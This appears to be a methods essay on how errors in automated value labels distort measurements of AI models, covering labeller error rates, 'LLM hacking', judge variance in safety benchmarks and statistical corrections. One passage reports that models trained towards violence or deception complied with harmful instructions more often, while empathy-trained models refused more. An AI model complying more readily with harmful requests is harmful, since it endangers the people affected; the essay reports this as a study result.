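Suppose 3% of a model's answers express justice, and a labeller has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly labels 2.4% of all answers and wrongly labels another 4.85%, so the justice label appears on 7.25% of them. Two thirds of those labels are wrong. With the same labeller and other true shares, the results are:

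| True share | Observed share | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 3% | 7.25% | 67% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

At a true share of 20%, misses and false labels cancel out. The labels overstate rarer values and understate more common ones, so a chart of the labels will show a more even spread of values than the dataset has. For rare values, specificity affects the observed share far more than recall does. At a true share of 3%, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the observed share by about one point, while losing one point of recall lowers it by only 0.03 points.

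Real error rates can be much larger than these. If 20% of the tweets in a collection express care, Claude Sonnet 4 would label 47% of the collection as expressing care, at the error rates Skórski and Landowska estimated. Their average human coder would label about 15% that way.

Very small shares are unreliable even when specificity is very high. In Huang and colleagues' 308,210 conversations, a labeller with 99.99% specificity would produce about 30 false "amorality" labels, roughly as many "amorality" labels as the study reported in total.

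Errors of this kind mainly make descriptions of datasets less accurate. A developer who sees justice labels on 7.25% of the training data may decide that the data needs no more examples of justice, even though the true share is less than half that.

### Equal and unequal errors

Comparisons can survive errors that would ruin a description. Suppose a second model expresses justice in 6% of its answers, twice as often as the first, and the labeller is equally accurate on both. The observed shares are 7.25% and 9.5%, which puts the models in the right order. Subtracting one share from the other gives a simple rule:

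observed difference = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier here is 0.75, so a true difference of 3 points shrinks to 2.25. A doubling looks like an increase of about a third. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the study needs about 2,400 answers per model, compared with about 750 if the labels were perfect. A team that stops at 750 will often report that the models don't differ.

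Labelling errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose two models both express justice in 3% of their answers, but the second one's refusals often repeat moral words from the request, as in "I can't help you get an unfair advantage over the other applicants." If the labeller mistakes many of these for expressions of justice, its specificity on that model's answers might drop to 90%. It would then label 12.1% of the second model's answers as expressing justice, against 7.25% of the first's. With 1,000 answers from each model, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Collecting more answers would only make the false difference look more certain.

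The second model would still rank first even if the first model's true share were 6%, twice the second model's. A reversal like this could also explain why two instruments gave opposite signs for fairness in party manifestos.

AI models differ in how long their answers are, how often they refuse and how much of the question they repeat, so there is little reason to expect labelling errors to be equal across models. The same goes for one model before and after training, because training changes its style along with its values.

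### Thirty-seven annotation tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets. One task was to judge whether sentences in British party manifestos lean left or right on economics. For each task, they compiled hypotheses comparing two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They tested all 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels, then again with labels from 18 language models, using at least five prompts per task.

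The model's labels could mislead by producing a significant difference where the human labels gave none, missing one that the human labels gave, or producing one in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of two rates: the rate of false positives among hypotheses for which the human labels gave no significant difference, and the combined rate of misses and reversals among the rest.

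| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest did hardly better than random ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the figure from the human labels.

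High label accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the labels did more harm than random errors would have at the same F1. Random errors affect both groups equally and mostly hide differences between them, so this result suggests that the models' errors affected the groups unequally.

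In a regression by Baumann and colleagues, the style of the prompt did little to predict wrong conclusions. Differences between tasks accounted for 20.8% of the variation that the regression explained, and F1 for 7.7%. Whether the prompt included examples accounted for 0.1%, and whether it was detailed or brief for 0.01%. However, the regression explained only about 15% of the total variation, and it held F1 constant, so it leaves out any benefit a better prompt brings by making the labels more accurate.

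Prompts can also matter a great deal in a single study. A researcher who tried all the models and prompts and reported only the most convenient result could have found a difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues call this LLM hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a significant result. The term also covers honest researchers reaching a wrong conclusion by accident, which the 31% measures.

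### Objections and newer models

None of the 37 tasks involved labelling moral or Schwartz values, though several, such as ideology and issue framing, need similar judgment. These tasks were among the riskiest, and some models led to wrong conclusions over 65% of the time. Humour detection was the safest, with wrong conclusions as little as 5% of the time.

Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that the choice of model or prompt can greatly change a result, even when the labels are fairly accurate, but he questions parts of the calculation behind the 31% figure. It treats the human labels as correct, although a good language model may be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who supplied some of them. It also depends on a fixed significance threshold. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the study counts a missed difference,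 even though the two results are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found that errors peaked near the threshold, with false-positive rates close to 70% when the human labels fell just short of significance, but they also found many errors far from the threshold.

Card also objects that many of the hypotheses were artificial. About half came from automatic splits, such as texts with a certain word against texts without it. The word may affect how a language model labels a text, so the model is likely to make different errors in the two groups. The objection is fair for social science, where few people would test such a hypothesis, but these splits make the results more relevant to alignment research, because answers from two AI models also differ systematically in wording.

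To get cleaner human labels, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. This partly answers the objection about human error, but it also removes the hardest texts, which a real value-labelling project would have to keep.

The strongest models in the test were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer models have long since overtaken them. The study closest to a replication with newer models is by Nakamura and colleagues, whose 13 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It supports the objection about human labels. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible, and comparing their labels doesn't show which is the case. The researchers also had 165 crowd workers label some of the texts, and the language models agreed with the three researchers more than the crowd workers did. Some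 of the "wrong" conclusions in the earlier study may therefore have been right. But the newer study's main tests compare labels, and good agreement doesn't rule out unequal errors between two groups.

Card describes a study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and others that also replaced the original labels in published studies with labels from several language models. The estimates from different models were mostly similar, with some extreme outliers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took seven combinations of settings that produced a wrong conclusion with one model and tried them on the first eligible model released afterwards. Six of them no longer led to the wrong conclusion. Many of these wrong conclusions therefore seem to come from the quirks of a particular model, so a finding that holds for only one labeller deserves little trust.

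### Scores that depend on the judge

Alignment benchmarks often use a language model as a judge, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined how much the choice of judge affects the score. Three judges rated 141 answers that four AI models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. About 94% of the answers were safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the few borderline ones.

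The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, which fits the weak effect that Baumann and colleagues found. But another 12.4% arose because rewording the prompt affected some judges more than others, so a prompt tested on one judge may not work the same way on another.

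The usual margin of error does not account for any of this, because it reflects only the number of answers. Adding answers makes it smaller but does not reduce uncertainty about the judge, which shrinks only when the team adds judges. In the safety test and a second one on political labels, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. A score published as accurate to within 3 points would then be accurate only to within about 6 to 10.

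Differences between judges affect single scores more than rankings. If one judge is stricter than another with every model, it lowers all the scores, so its strictness largely cancels out when a team compares models under that judge. A ranking changes when a judge is stricter with one model than with the others, which is another case of unequal error. So two models' value scores may be comparable within one study but not across studies that use different judges. The decomposition can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, because it measures only how much they differ.

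### Training on labelled pairs

Errors have a different effect when developers use value labels to choose training data, because the model learns from whatever the labelled texts have in common. The fullest test is *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026), which examines what else changes when a developer trains a model to express a value such as empathy.

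They combined four public preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. A small language model, Mistral-Instruct v0.3, listed the values in every chosen and rejected response, using the prompt that Huang and colleagues had written for Claude. This model did worst of the thirteen models in Nakamura and colleagues' study.

For each of 15 values, Arora and colleagues kept the pairs in which the extractor (their labelling model) found the value in exactly one response. If that was the rejected response, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses so that training would always reward the value. They trained eight open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, separately on each set of pairs. The table shows six of the 15 values. The last column gives the share of the trained models' answers in which the extractor found the value when a system prompt also told the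 models to express it.

| Value | Pairs | Flipped | Precision according to people | Answers with the value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 53% | 38% | 71% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 55% | 84% | 25% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 49% | 73% | 22% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 54% | 54% | 14% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 48% | 79% | 50% |
| Violence | 637 | 64% | 99% | 3% |

The precision figures come from a check of 100 responses per value. Three annotators saw each response with four possible values, the target and three others, and could tick any or none. Precision averaged 77% across the 15 values under a lenient rule, which counted a label as correct if at least one annotator ticked it. A stricter rule required all three annotators to tick a value. It also gave 77%, but only after the researchers dropped the 46% of examples on which no value got all three ticks.

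The average gives empathy and violence equal weight, although the empathy set is about a hundred times larger. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers precision to about 64%. Arora and colleagues suggest that empathy scored badly because AI assistants are empathetic by default, so people tick it only when a response is unusually empathetic. Huang and colleagues' reviewers had the same difficulty with values that assistants express by default. If that is the reason, many of the disputed labels may be defensible under a looser definition of empathy, but a model trained on them would learn ordinary politeness as empathy.

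The annotators also judged only whether the value was present in one response, and nobody checked whether it was absent from the other. Training on a pair of responses teaches empathy only if one is empathetic and the other is not. If both are empathetic and the extractor missed the empathy in one, training rewards some other difference between them, perhaps length or tone.

False labels are more harmful in the flipped pairs. Suppose annotators rejected a response because it was vague, but the extractor wrongly labelled it as empathetic. Flipping the pair would then train the model to be vague. Across the 15 sets, about 52% of the pairs were flipped, so this could happen often.

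### Measuring success with the same extractor

To test whether the training had worked, Arora and colleagues gave the models 6,360 writing prompts on political issues and used the same extractor to count values in the answers. This test is circular because the extractor also selected the training pairs. If it labelled any response that begins "I understand how you feel" as empathetic, it would select pairs that reward the phrase, the trained model would learn to use it, and the extractor would then count more empathy. The result would look the same whether the model had learned empathy or a stock phrase.

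The results for empathy fit this worry, since it had the lowest precision of all 15 values in the human check and the highest measured expression after training. An extractor that over-labels empathy in the training data will probably over-label it in the answers too. The choice of prompts may also have raised the measured expression of justice, which naturally comes up in essays about politics.

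Arora and colleagues repeated the test on one model with a different training method and different temperature settings, and the value counts hardly changed. These checks show that the counts are stable, but they can't show that the extractor's labels were correct, because they used the same extractor.

Much of the increase also came from the system prompt. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the system prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Training on the labelled pairs therefore added little in a model that already followed instructions. In the untuned version of Llama 3.1, the system prompt alone had no effect, training raised the figure from 1.4% to 8.8%, and the two together raised it to 27.4%. Part of the rise to 27.4% may have occurred because training on any conversations helps an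 untuned model follow a system prompt. Researchers could measure how much by training a model on randomly chosen pairs.

Other results in the study don't depend on the extractor. A separate language model, o4-mini, judged whether the trained models complied with 500 harmful instructions. Models steered towards empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before, and models steered towards violence or deception refused less often. The same judge checked responses for human-like language, such as claims to have feelings. Models trained for any of the values became more validating and expressed more empathy towards the user. Another team had tested judges for this task against 37 human raters on 924 turns of dialogue, and the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which have fixed answers, hardly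 changed.

The study shows that the procedure changed the models' behaviour and left their general abilities intact. It is weaker evidence about which value caused each change. Training on the pairs labelled as empathy may well have made models refuse more even if empathy itself does not have that effect. The refusal results also come from models that had both the training and the system prompt, and an instruction to express violence could reduce refusals without any labelled data.

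*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how easily misinformation influences language models, took a stricter approach. Three people graded the models' replies without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The study excluded a language model's grades from its results, reasoning that it is circular for one language model to grade another's output. That is stricter than necessary, because a model can give independent evidence if it played no part in choosing the training data and people have checked its grades on the same kind of text. The problem in the value induction study is that the same model helped choose the training data and judged the results.

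### Two evaluators of simulated people

The choice of evaluator can matter even when nobody trains on its labels. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether AI agents can stand in for people with different values. They based about 1,200 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and placed each one on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival, which stresses economic and physical security, to self-expression. The characters then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age.

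The researchers needed a language model to label the values each character expressed in the conversations. To choose one, they had two people and two models evaluate the same 40 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha with the people was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10, barely better than chance, for GPT-5.2. They chose Gemini, but it agreed much more with one annotator (alpha 0.67) than with the other (0.35), who came from a different cultural background.

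In Gemini's ratings, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, but fewer than 7% changed their values later. Atif and colleagues call the percentages approximate and rest their conclusions on this contrast. However, an evaluator that makes consistent mistakes could produce the same contrast. Suppose every character expressed its assigned values perfectly, and the evaluator rated characters correctly 70% of the time on each of two scales, with independent errors. If both scales have to match, only 49% of the characters would seem faithful. The evaluator would probably repeat its mistakes when it judged the same characters later, so few would seem to change. In this study, Gemini gave the early and overall ratings in a single reply, and the overall rating included the early conversations.

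The same problem affects the finding that many characters with a balanced position seemed to move towards survival values. They were talking about farm prices, unemployment benefits and pensions, so they had to mention economic security whatever their values were. Language models in other studies also chose Schwartz's security value too often. The movement may be real, but the evaluator's labels alone are not enough to establish it.

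When the researchers removed details such as age, religion and occupation from the characters, the share of GPT-4o's characters that seemed faithful rose from 44% to 71%. This increase is harder to explain by a constant error, because an evaluator that made the same mistakes in both conditions would not produce it. But the second figure comes from only 82 characters, whom the researchers selected to cover all the value combinations evenly, so some of the increase could come from the different mix of values.

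### When errors matter little

A team can use imperfect labels to show that one model talks about fairness far more than another, but it needs a rough idea of how much the labeller's error rates could differ between the models. If the team knows that specificity is between 90% and 95% for both models, unequal false alarms can create a gap of at most about 5 points. They can't account for a gap of 30 points, though differences in recall might if the value is common.

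Errors also do little harm when the labels only decide what people read next, as in a dictionary search for rare examples. Readers waste time on wrongly flagged texts and don't see the examples the labeller missed.

Training can tolerate scattered mistakes, as Reidsma and Carletta's simulations suggested. If the wrongly labelled pairs in the honesty set differ in many unrelated ways, the model will still learn mostly from the honest responses. But if most of the wrongly labelled responses are longer, the model learns to write longer responses, and adding more pairs labelled the same way would also strengthen that tendency.

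## How should value labels be checked and corrected?

The right check depends on what the team wants to claim, such as how common justice is in a dataset or which of two models expresses it more often. The team should write down the claim before looking at the labels, so that it can't choose a claim to fit them.

Suppose a team has run the labeller from the earlier justice example, which has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, on 100,000 AI responses. It labelled 7,250 of them (7.25%) "justice". The true share is again 3%, but the team doesn't yet know that share or the labeller's error rates.

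### Write the codebook, then freeze it

The codebook has to specify how long a labeled passage should be, how many values it can have, whether mentioning a value is enough, and whose values count. Several labels were defensible for the reply about revenge because these questions were unsettled. Coders then try the rules on pilot texts, compare their labels, and rewrite any rules that caused trouble.

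Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, describe one of the most thorough efforts of this kind, which produced the data for Touché's 2024 competition. Sixty-six researchers experienced in studying values labelled news articles and party manifestos in nine languages with the 19 refined Schwartz values. To train, they read a written guide and then worked through flashcards at four levels of difficulty, each showing a sentence and several candidate values. Then they all annotated the same political speech and discussed where their labels differed. Project leaders met weekly to settle hard cases and added their decisions to the guide.

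Those updates continued during coding, so early texts may have been coded under slightly different rules from later ones. Krippendorff's requirements don't allow the rules to change partway through. In a smaller project, it is easy enough to finish revising the codebook on pilot texts, then freeze it and code a fresh sample.

*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to freeze the prompt, compare candidate models on human-coded texts, and keep a separate test set if they revise the prompt. The separate set is needed because a prompt rewritten ten times to fit the same 200 texts will perform better on those texts than on others.

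### Draw the sample

A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 30 that express justice. That is enough to estimate roughly how often responses express justice, but not to estimate recall, whose 95% interval would run from about 66% to 94%.

Extra draws help. The team can split the dataset by the automated label and check 500 responses from each part. A typical result would be:

| Automated label | Responses | Checked | Justice found by coders | Weight | Estimated justice responses |
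|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Justice" | 7,250 | 500 | 166 | 14.5 | 2,407 |
| No label | 92,750 | 500 | 3 | 185.5 | 557 |

The coders found justice in 16.9% of the checked responses, but that figure overstates the overall rate because the team deliberately oversampled flagged responses. Weighting corrects for this by counting each checked response as the number of responses it was drawn to represent, 14.5 in the first row and 185.5 in the second. The weighted estimate is that justice appears in 2,964 responses, or 3.0%. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimate, is just under 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for 1,000 responses drawn at random.

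The table's 81% estimate for recall is still uncertain because the coders found only three missed cases. The estimate would be 93% if they had found one and 68% if they had found six. A team that needs a precise estimate has to read many more unlabelled responses. It can sample more heavily from those that a second labeller flags, as long as it weights the responses to correct for the uneven sampling.

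Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, state that such weighting requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chance can differ from text to text. A team that checks only the flagged responses gives the others no chance of selection, so it can measure precision but can't find values that the labels missed.

Hand-picking texts also makes precision estimates unreliable. For *ValuesML*, the project leaders chose news articles that looked likely to express values, because earlier work suggested that only about a third of ordinary texts do. This saved a lot of expert time, and Scharfbillig and colleagues say that the collection doesn't represent news in general. But a labeller's precision will probably be higher on those articles than on an ordinary day's news.

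### Code it blind

At least two trained coders should label the sample independently, without seeing the program's labels. The team also has to mix the flagged and unflagged responses in random order, or the coders will soon notice which group they are reading.

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) offer a useful example in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, although they didn't label values. They studied how people phrase requests for advice to AI assistants, and had a language model record features of each reply, such as whether it gave a direct answer. To test whether the model disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other, one of the researchers and a paid outsider recoded 100 replies on six features without seeing the model's labels.

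The researchers report that the model met this standard on five of the six features, but their published coefficients support this for only three. For example, on whether a reply asked for clarification, the two people had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, while the model had 0.65 with one and 0.52 with the other.

They also recalculated one of their main findings from the human labels, which is useful because a labeller can agree fairly well with people and still get the conclusion wrong. They had found that long, rambling requests with little information rarely get a direct answer. In the 100 replies, the model's labels put the rate of direct answers at 40% for ordinary requests and 20% for rambling ones. One annotator's labels gave 100% and 43%, while the other's gave 92% and 93%, which is no drop. They report that the contrast appears under both annotators, but for direct answers it appears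 under only one. The second annotator had read the definition loosely, and a recode under the strict rule raised the kappa with the model from −0.02 to 0.33. A vague definition would explain the mismatch, though a recode to a stricter reading is weaker evidence than a blind first pass.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their other checks test reliability rather than validity. Their model gave similar answers when they ran it twice, and the same patterns appeared in separate collections of chats, but a model that was "stably wrong" would pass both tests.

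### Report every value and every model separately

For each value, readers need the number of correct, false and missed labels, and how well the coders agreed with each other and with the program. For *ValuesML*, alpha on the ten basic values was 0.546 overall, but it ranged from 0.367 for the German texts to 0.696 for the Greek ones. Anyone using the German texts should therefore go by the German figure rather than the overall one.

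The researchers calculated alpha only on passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half of the words in common, so it leaves out passages that only one of them thought expressed a value. Annotators often find it harder to decide whether a value is present than to name it, so agreement on the whole task was probably lower. Senior researchers then settled the disagreements, which may well have improved the labels, but the alphas measure agreement before that step.

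Comparing two AI models requires a checked sample from each. With 500 random responses per model, a team could tell a specificity of 95% from one of 90%. It could not compare recall, because each sample would contain only about 15 cases of justice and the margin of error would be around 20 points. Extra draws are therefore worthwhile for each model too.

### Repeat the analysis with other labellers

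McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight models on four political annotation tasks, and no model was best on all four. Asking a model to play a role or reason step by step sometimes improved its labels and sometimes made them worse. Some medium-sized models beat larger ones from the same family. Newer models may be less erratic, but a team still can't know which one suits its codebook without trying several on texts that have already been coded.

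Once the team has settled on a main labeller, it should rerun the whole analysis with at least one other, preferably from a different developer. It should choose the alternatives in advance and report every result.

Rerunning an analysis with a different model can confirm one part of a finding and cast doubt on another. Baek and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and again found six dimensions in how people phrase requests, but two pairs of the original dimensions had merged and two new ones had appeared. Both models come from Anthropic, so the rerun would not have revealed any mistakes they share.

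### Do the labels form Schwartz's circle?

Some checks need no reference labels. If Schwartz's theory holds for texts, those that express one value should also express its neighbours on his circle of values more often than its opposites. If the labels don't follow this pattern, they may be faulty.

Scharfbillig and colleagues ran this test on their own data. For each pair of values, they divided how often the two occurred in the same sentence by how often they would by chance. Some results fit the theory. Stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, had a ratio of 1.42, while stimulation and conformity, which are opposites, had 0.27. But power had a lower ratio with its neighbour achievement (0.47) than with benevolence (0.55), which is on the far side of the circle. The highest ratio, 2.41, was for tradition and hedonism, which should conflict. The researchers attributed this to passages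 about festivals and national celebrations.

The published ratios average 0.71 for the ten neighbouring pairs and 0.85 for the five opposite pairs, the reverse of what the theory predicts. This reversal depends on one opposite pair, tradition and hedonism, the two least common of the ten values. Without that pair, the average for opposites drops to 0.46.

The coding rules probably distorted the test as well. Annotators had to look for one dominant value in ambiguous cases, and neighbouring values are the hardest to tell apart. A coder unsure whether a sentence expressed tradition or conformity would therefore label it with only one of them. The ratio for those two values, which share a wedge of the circle, was only 0.33. A fairer test would use labels from coders who answered a separate question about each value.

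The pattern was clearer in *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a study of private messages. Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat histories, and a language model rated each conversation on Schwartz's ten values. The average correlation between the ratings for two values fell steadily as the values got farther apart on Schwartz's circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites.

But the prompt instructed the model to act as an assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory, and the model rated all ten values together. A model applying the theory might give a conversation a low score for conformity simply because it has just given it a high one for stimulation. The circle would then come from the prompt rather than the conversations. Asking the model about one value at a time, without naming Schwartz, would help separate the two explanations.

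To protect privacy, Koo and colleagues had no outside coders check the labels. The participants provided a better test. Before seeing any results, they answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards an adviser than towards a friend. When neutral answers are excluded, their answers matched the model's labels on the direction of the difference 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This evidence is independent of the model, but the questions covered only the largest differences the model had found for each person, so the evidence doesn't extend to small differences.

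Even if the labels reproduced Schwartz's circle of values perfectly, the most common mistakes would go undetected. Many language models mislabel universalism as benevolence, and because these values are neighbours on the circle, confusing them barely changes its shape.

*ValuesML* also compares the values in party manifestos with the parties' ideologies. As expected, ecological parties scored highest on care for nature and conservative parties on tradition. The scores come from a classifier trained on the dataset, so this pattern is evidence for the classifier and its training labels together. The researchers also suggest comparing text labels with surveys of people's values and with the judgments of ordinary readers.

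### Change one value and nothing else

Another test is to edit a text so that only the value changes and see whether the label follows. The advice to report a cheating colleague could end in three ways:

- "so that he can't hurt anyone else"
- "so that everyone gets the same chance"
- "because she is in charge"

A good labeller should change its label when someone edits a reply to express a different value, such as fairness or authority instead of care. It should keep the same label when someone rephrases the reply, adds a neutral sentence or repeats the user's words without endorsing them. This second group of edits tests for the weaknesses that make labelling errors differ between models.

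Baek and colleagues used this method to test their names for the six dimensions. They wrote down 24 predictions before any edited text existed. A separate language model then produced 180 pairs of original and edited requests, working only from plain descriptions of the changes. Twenty of the predictions held. For example, adding empty filler lowered the information density score by 2.12 standard deviations and moved the personal disclosure score by only 0.11. The researchers also ran their labeller twice on the same texts to check that the shifts were larger than its random variation.

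In one failed test, the score for a dimension named after soft, unsettled requirements fell when the researchers made requests more hesitant, so the name was wrong. In another, an edit meant to raise density, which is a ratio, added both information and words, so it was not a valid test. Before testing value labels this way, people should read the edited texts to confirm that each edit changed only what it was supposed to change.

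Edited texts tend to be clearer than real ones. A labeller that fails on them has a serious problem, but one that passes may still miss values that people express indirectly.

### Correcting a share

When a team has human labels for a random sample and automated labels for everything, it can use the first to correct the second. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. For a share or an average, it comes down to:

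corrected share = automated share of all texts + (human share − automated share in the checked texts)

Suppose the team checks 1,000 random responses. The coders find justice in 3.1% of them, and the program had labelled 7.4%. The program therefore overstates justice by 4.3 points in the sample, and the team subtracts that from the overall figure:

7.25% + (3.1% − 7.4%) = 2.95%

The correction works however bad the labeller is, because the random sample shows how large the labeller's average error is. Without the correction, even good labels can produce misleading results. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals in the later analysis contained the true value only 40% of the time.

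Comparing two models requires a separate correction for each. In the example where one model's refusals repeat moral words from the request, the program overstates the share of justice labels by about 9 points for that model and about 4 for the other. Subtracting each model's own error from its share removes this false difference. Subtracting the average error from both shares would leave the difference unchanged.

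### When correction makes things worse

The corrected share of 2.95% has a standard error of about 0.73 points. The coders' labels alone give 3.1% with a standard error of about 0.54 points, so the team would have had a more precise estimate if it had ignored its 100,000 automated labels.

This happens because the correction requires estimating the program's average error, and the program makes more errors than there are justice responses. Among 1,000 random responses, about 30 express justice, but the program wrongly labels about 49 others as justice and misses about 6 of the 30. The number of errors therefore varies more from sample to sample than the number of justice responses does.

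Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a general rule. When the checked sample is a small part of the dataset, the basic correction is worse than human labels alone if:

variance of the automated labels > 2 × covariance of the automated and human labels

Covariance measures how much the two sets of labels vary together. Here the left side is 0.067 and the right side is 0.044. With the same recall, the program would need a specificity of about 97.6% for correction to leave the standard error unchanged. At 99%, the standard error would fall to 0.40 points. The same program would also be useful for a more common value. If 30% of the responses expressed justice, correction would cut the standard error from 1.45 points to 0.97.

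Newer versions adjust how much weight the automated labels get. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a tuning factor, λ:

tuned share = human share + λ × (automated share of all texts − automated share of the checked texts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 uses the human labels alone. The method estimates the best value from the data, which is about 0.32 in this example. With that value, the estimated share is 3.05%, with a standard error of about 0.47 percentage points. The standard error from the human labels alone is 0.54 points, and reducing it to 0.47 would take roughly 320 more human-coded responses, so even these poor automated labels make the estimate more precise.

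Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, can also handle unequal sampling and more complicated analyses, such as whether longer responses express more justice. It first trains a model on the checked texts to predict the human label from the automated one and any other useful information. It might learn that a response labelled "justice" has only a 33% chance of deserving it. Each checked text then gets a corrected value:

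corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability that the text was checked

Unchecked texts keep their predicted values. In the sample with extra draws, a flagged response had a 500 in 7,250 chance of being selected for checking. If a selected response has a prediction of 0.33, its corrected value is about −4.5 when the coders find no justice and about 10 when they do. These values make no sense as labels for a single response, but they average out correctly over the dataset. This kind of correction therefore fixes totals and comparisons, but it doesn't identify which training pairs have the wrong label.

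Corrections also don't remove the need for a large enough sample. Baumann and colleagues tested corrections in their study of wrong conclusions and found that reducing false positives led to more missed differences.

### What the correction takes for granted

The team needs separate texts for developing the labeller and for correcting it. If the team tuned the prompt or trained the classifier on the 1,000 responses used for correction, the labeller's errors on those responses will be unusually small, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

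Setting aside separate texts for training solves the problem but uses up expensive labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to avoid this for teams that train their own classifier. The basic idea is to train the classifier several times, each time leaving out a different part of the coded texts, and to measure its errors only on the part left out. Every human label can then be used for both training and measuring errors.

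Missing labels can also make the sample non-random, for example if coders skip the longest or most disturbing conversations. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried gave biased results in such cases, including using human labels alone.

The correction also assumes that the coders are right. If both coders overlook half of the responses that express justice, the corrected share will be about half of what it should be, even though its standard error is small.

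### How much checking a claim deserves

*ValuesML* needed 66 annotators, 21 curators and nearly a year to label 2,648 texts. Few alignment teams have the resources for that, and most claims don't require it. Baek and colleagues paid their outside annotator about $10 an hour for roughly four hours. At that pace and pay, 1,000 responses would take one coder about 40 hours and cost $400, plus the cost of training the coder. This is little compared with the cost of building a dataset or training a model on it, so publishing value labels without any blind check is hard to excuse.

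Experts aren't always necessary. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert coders' alpha was only about 0.10 higher than non-experts', though they argue that experts also apply the theory more faithfully. Well-trained students may be able to apply a plain definition of care, but a team probably needs people who know the theory to distinguish between two kinds of conformity.

If the labels only help people find texts to read, a hundred spot checks are enough. To publish the share of texts that express a value, the team needs a random sample of several hundred to a few thousand texts, depending on how rare the value is. If the team wants only that share, it may not need automated labels. Ranking models requires a sample from each model and a second labeller. Before training on labelled pairs, the team should have coders read both responses in a random sample of pairs to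 confirm that only one expresses the value. If a claim is about a single response, someone should read that response.

Using a dictionary is defensible for finding candidate texts or tracking explicit words, but not for labelling values that people show without naming them.

A fine-tuned classifier makes sense when a team has thousands of coded texts, a settled codebook and a steady supply of the same kind of text. McLaren and colleagues note that such classifiers still beat general language models on many annotation tasks. The team needs to check the classifier again when the text comes from a new source.

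An LLM is the natural choice when the definitions are new or still changing, too few texts have been coded to train a classifier, or values are mostly implied. The team should pick the model by its results on the pilot texts and record the exact version and prompt. If other people will extend the dataset, a downloaded open model is safer.
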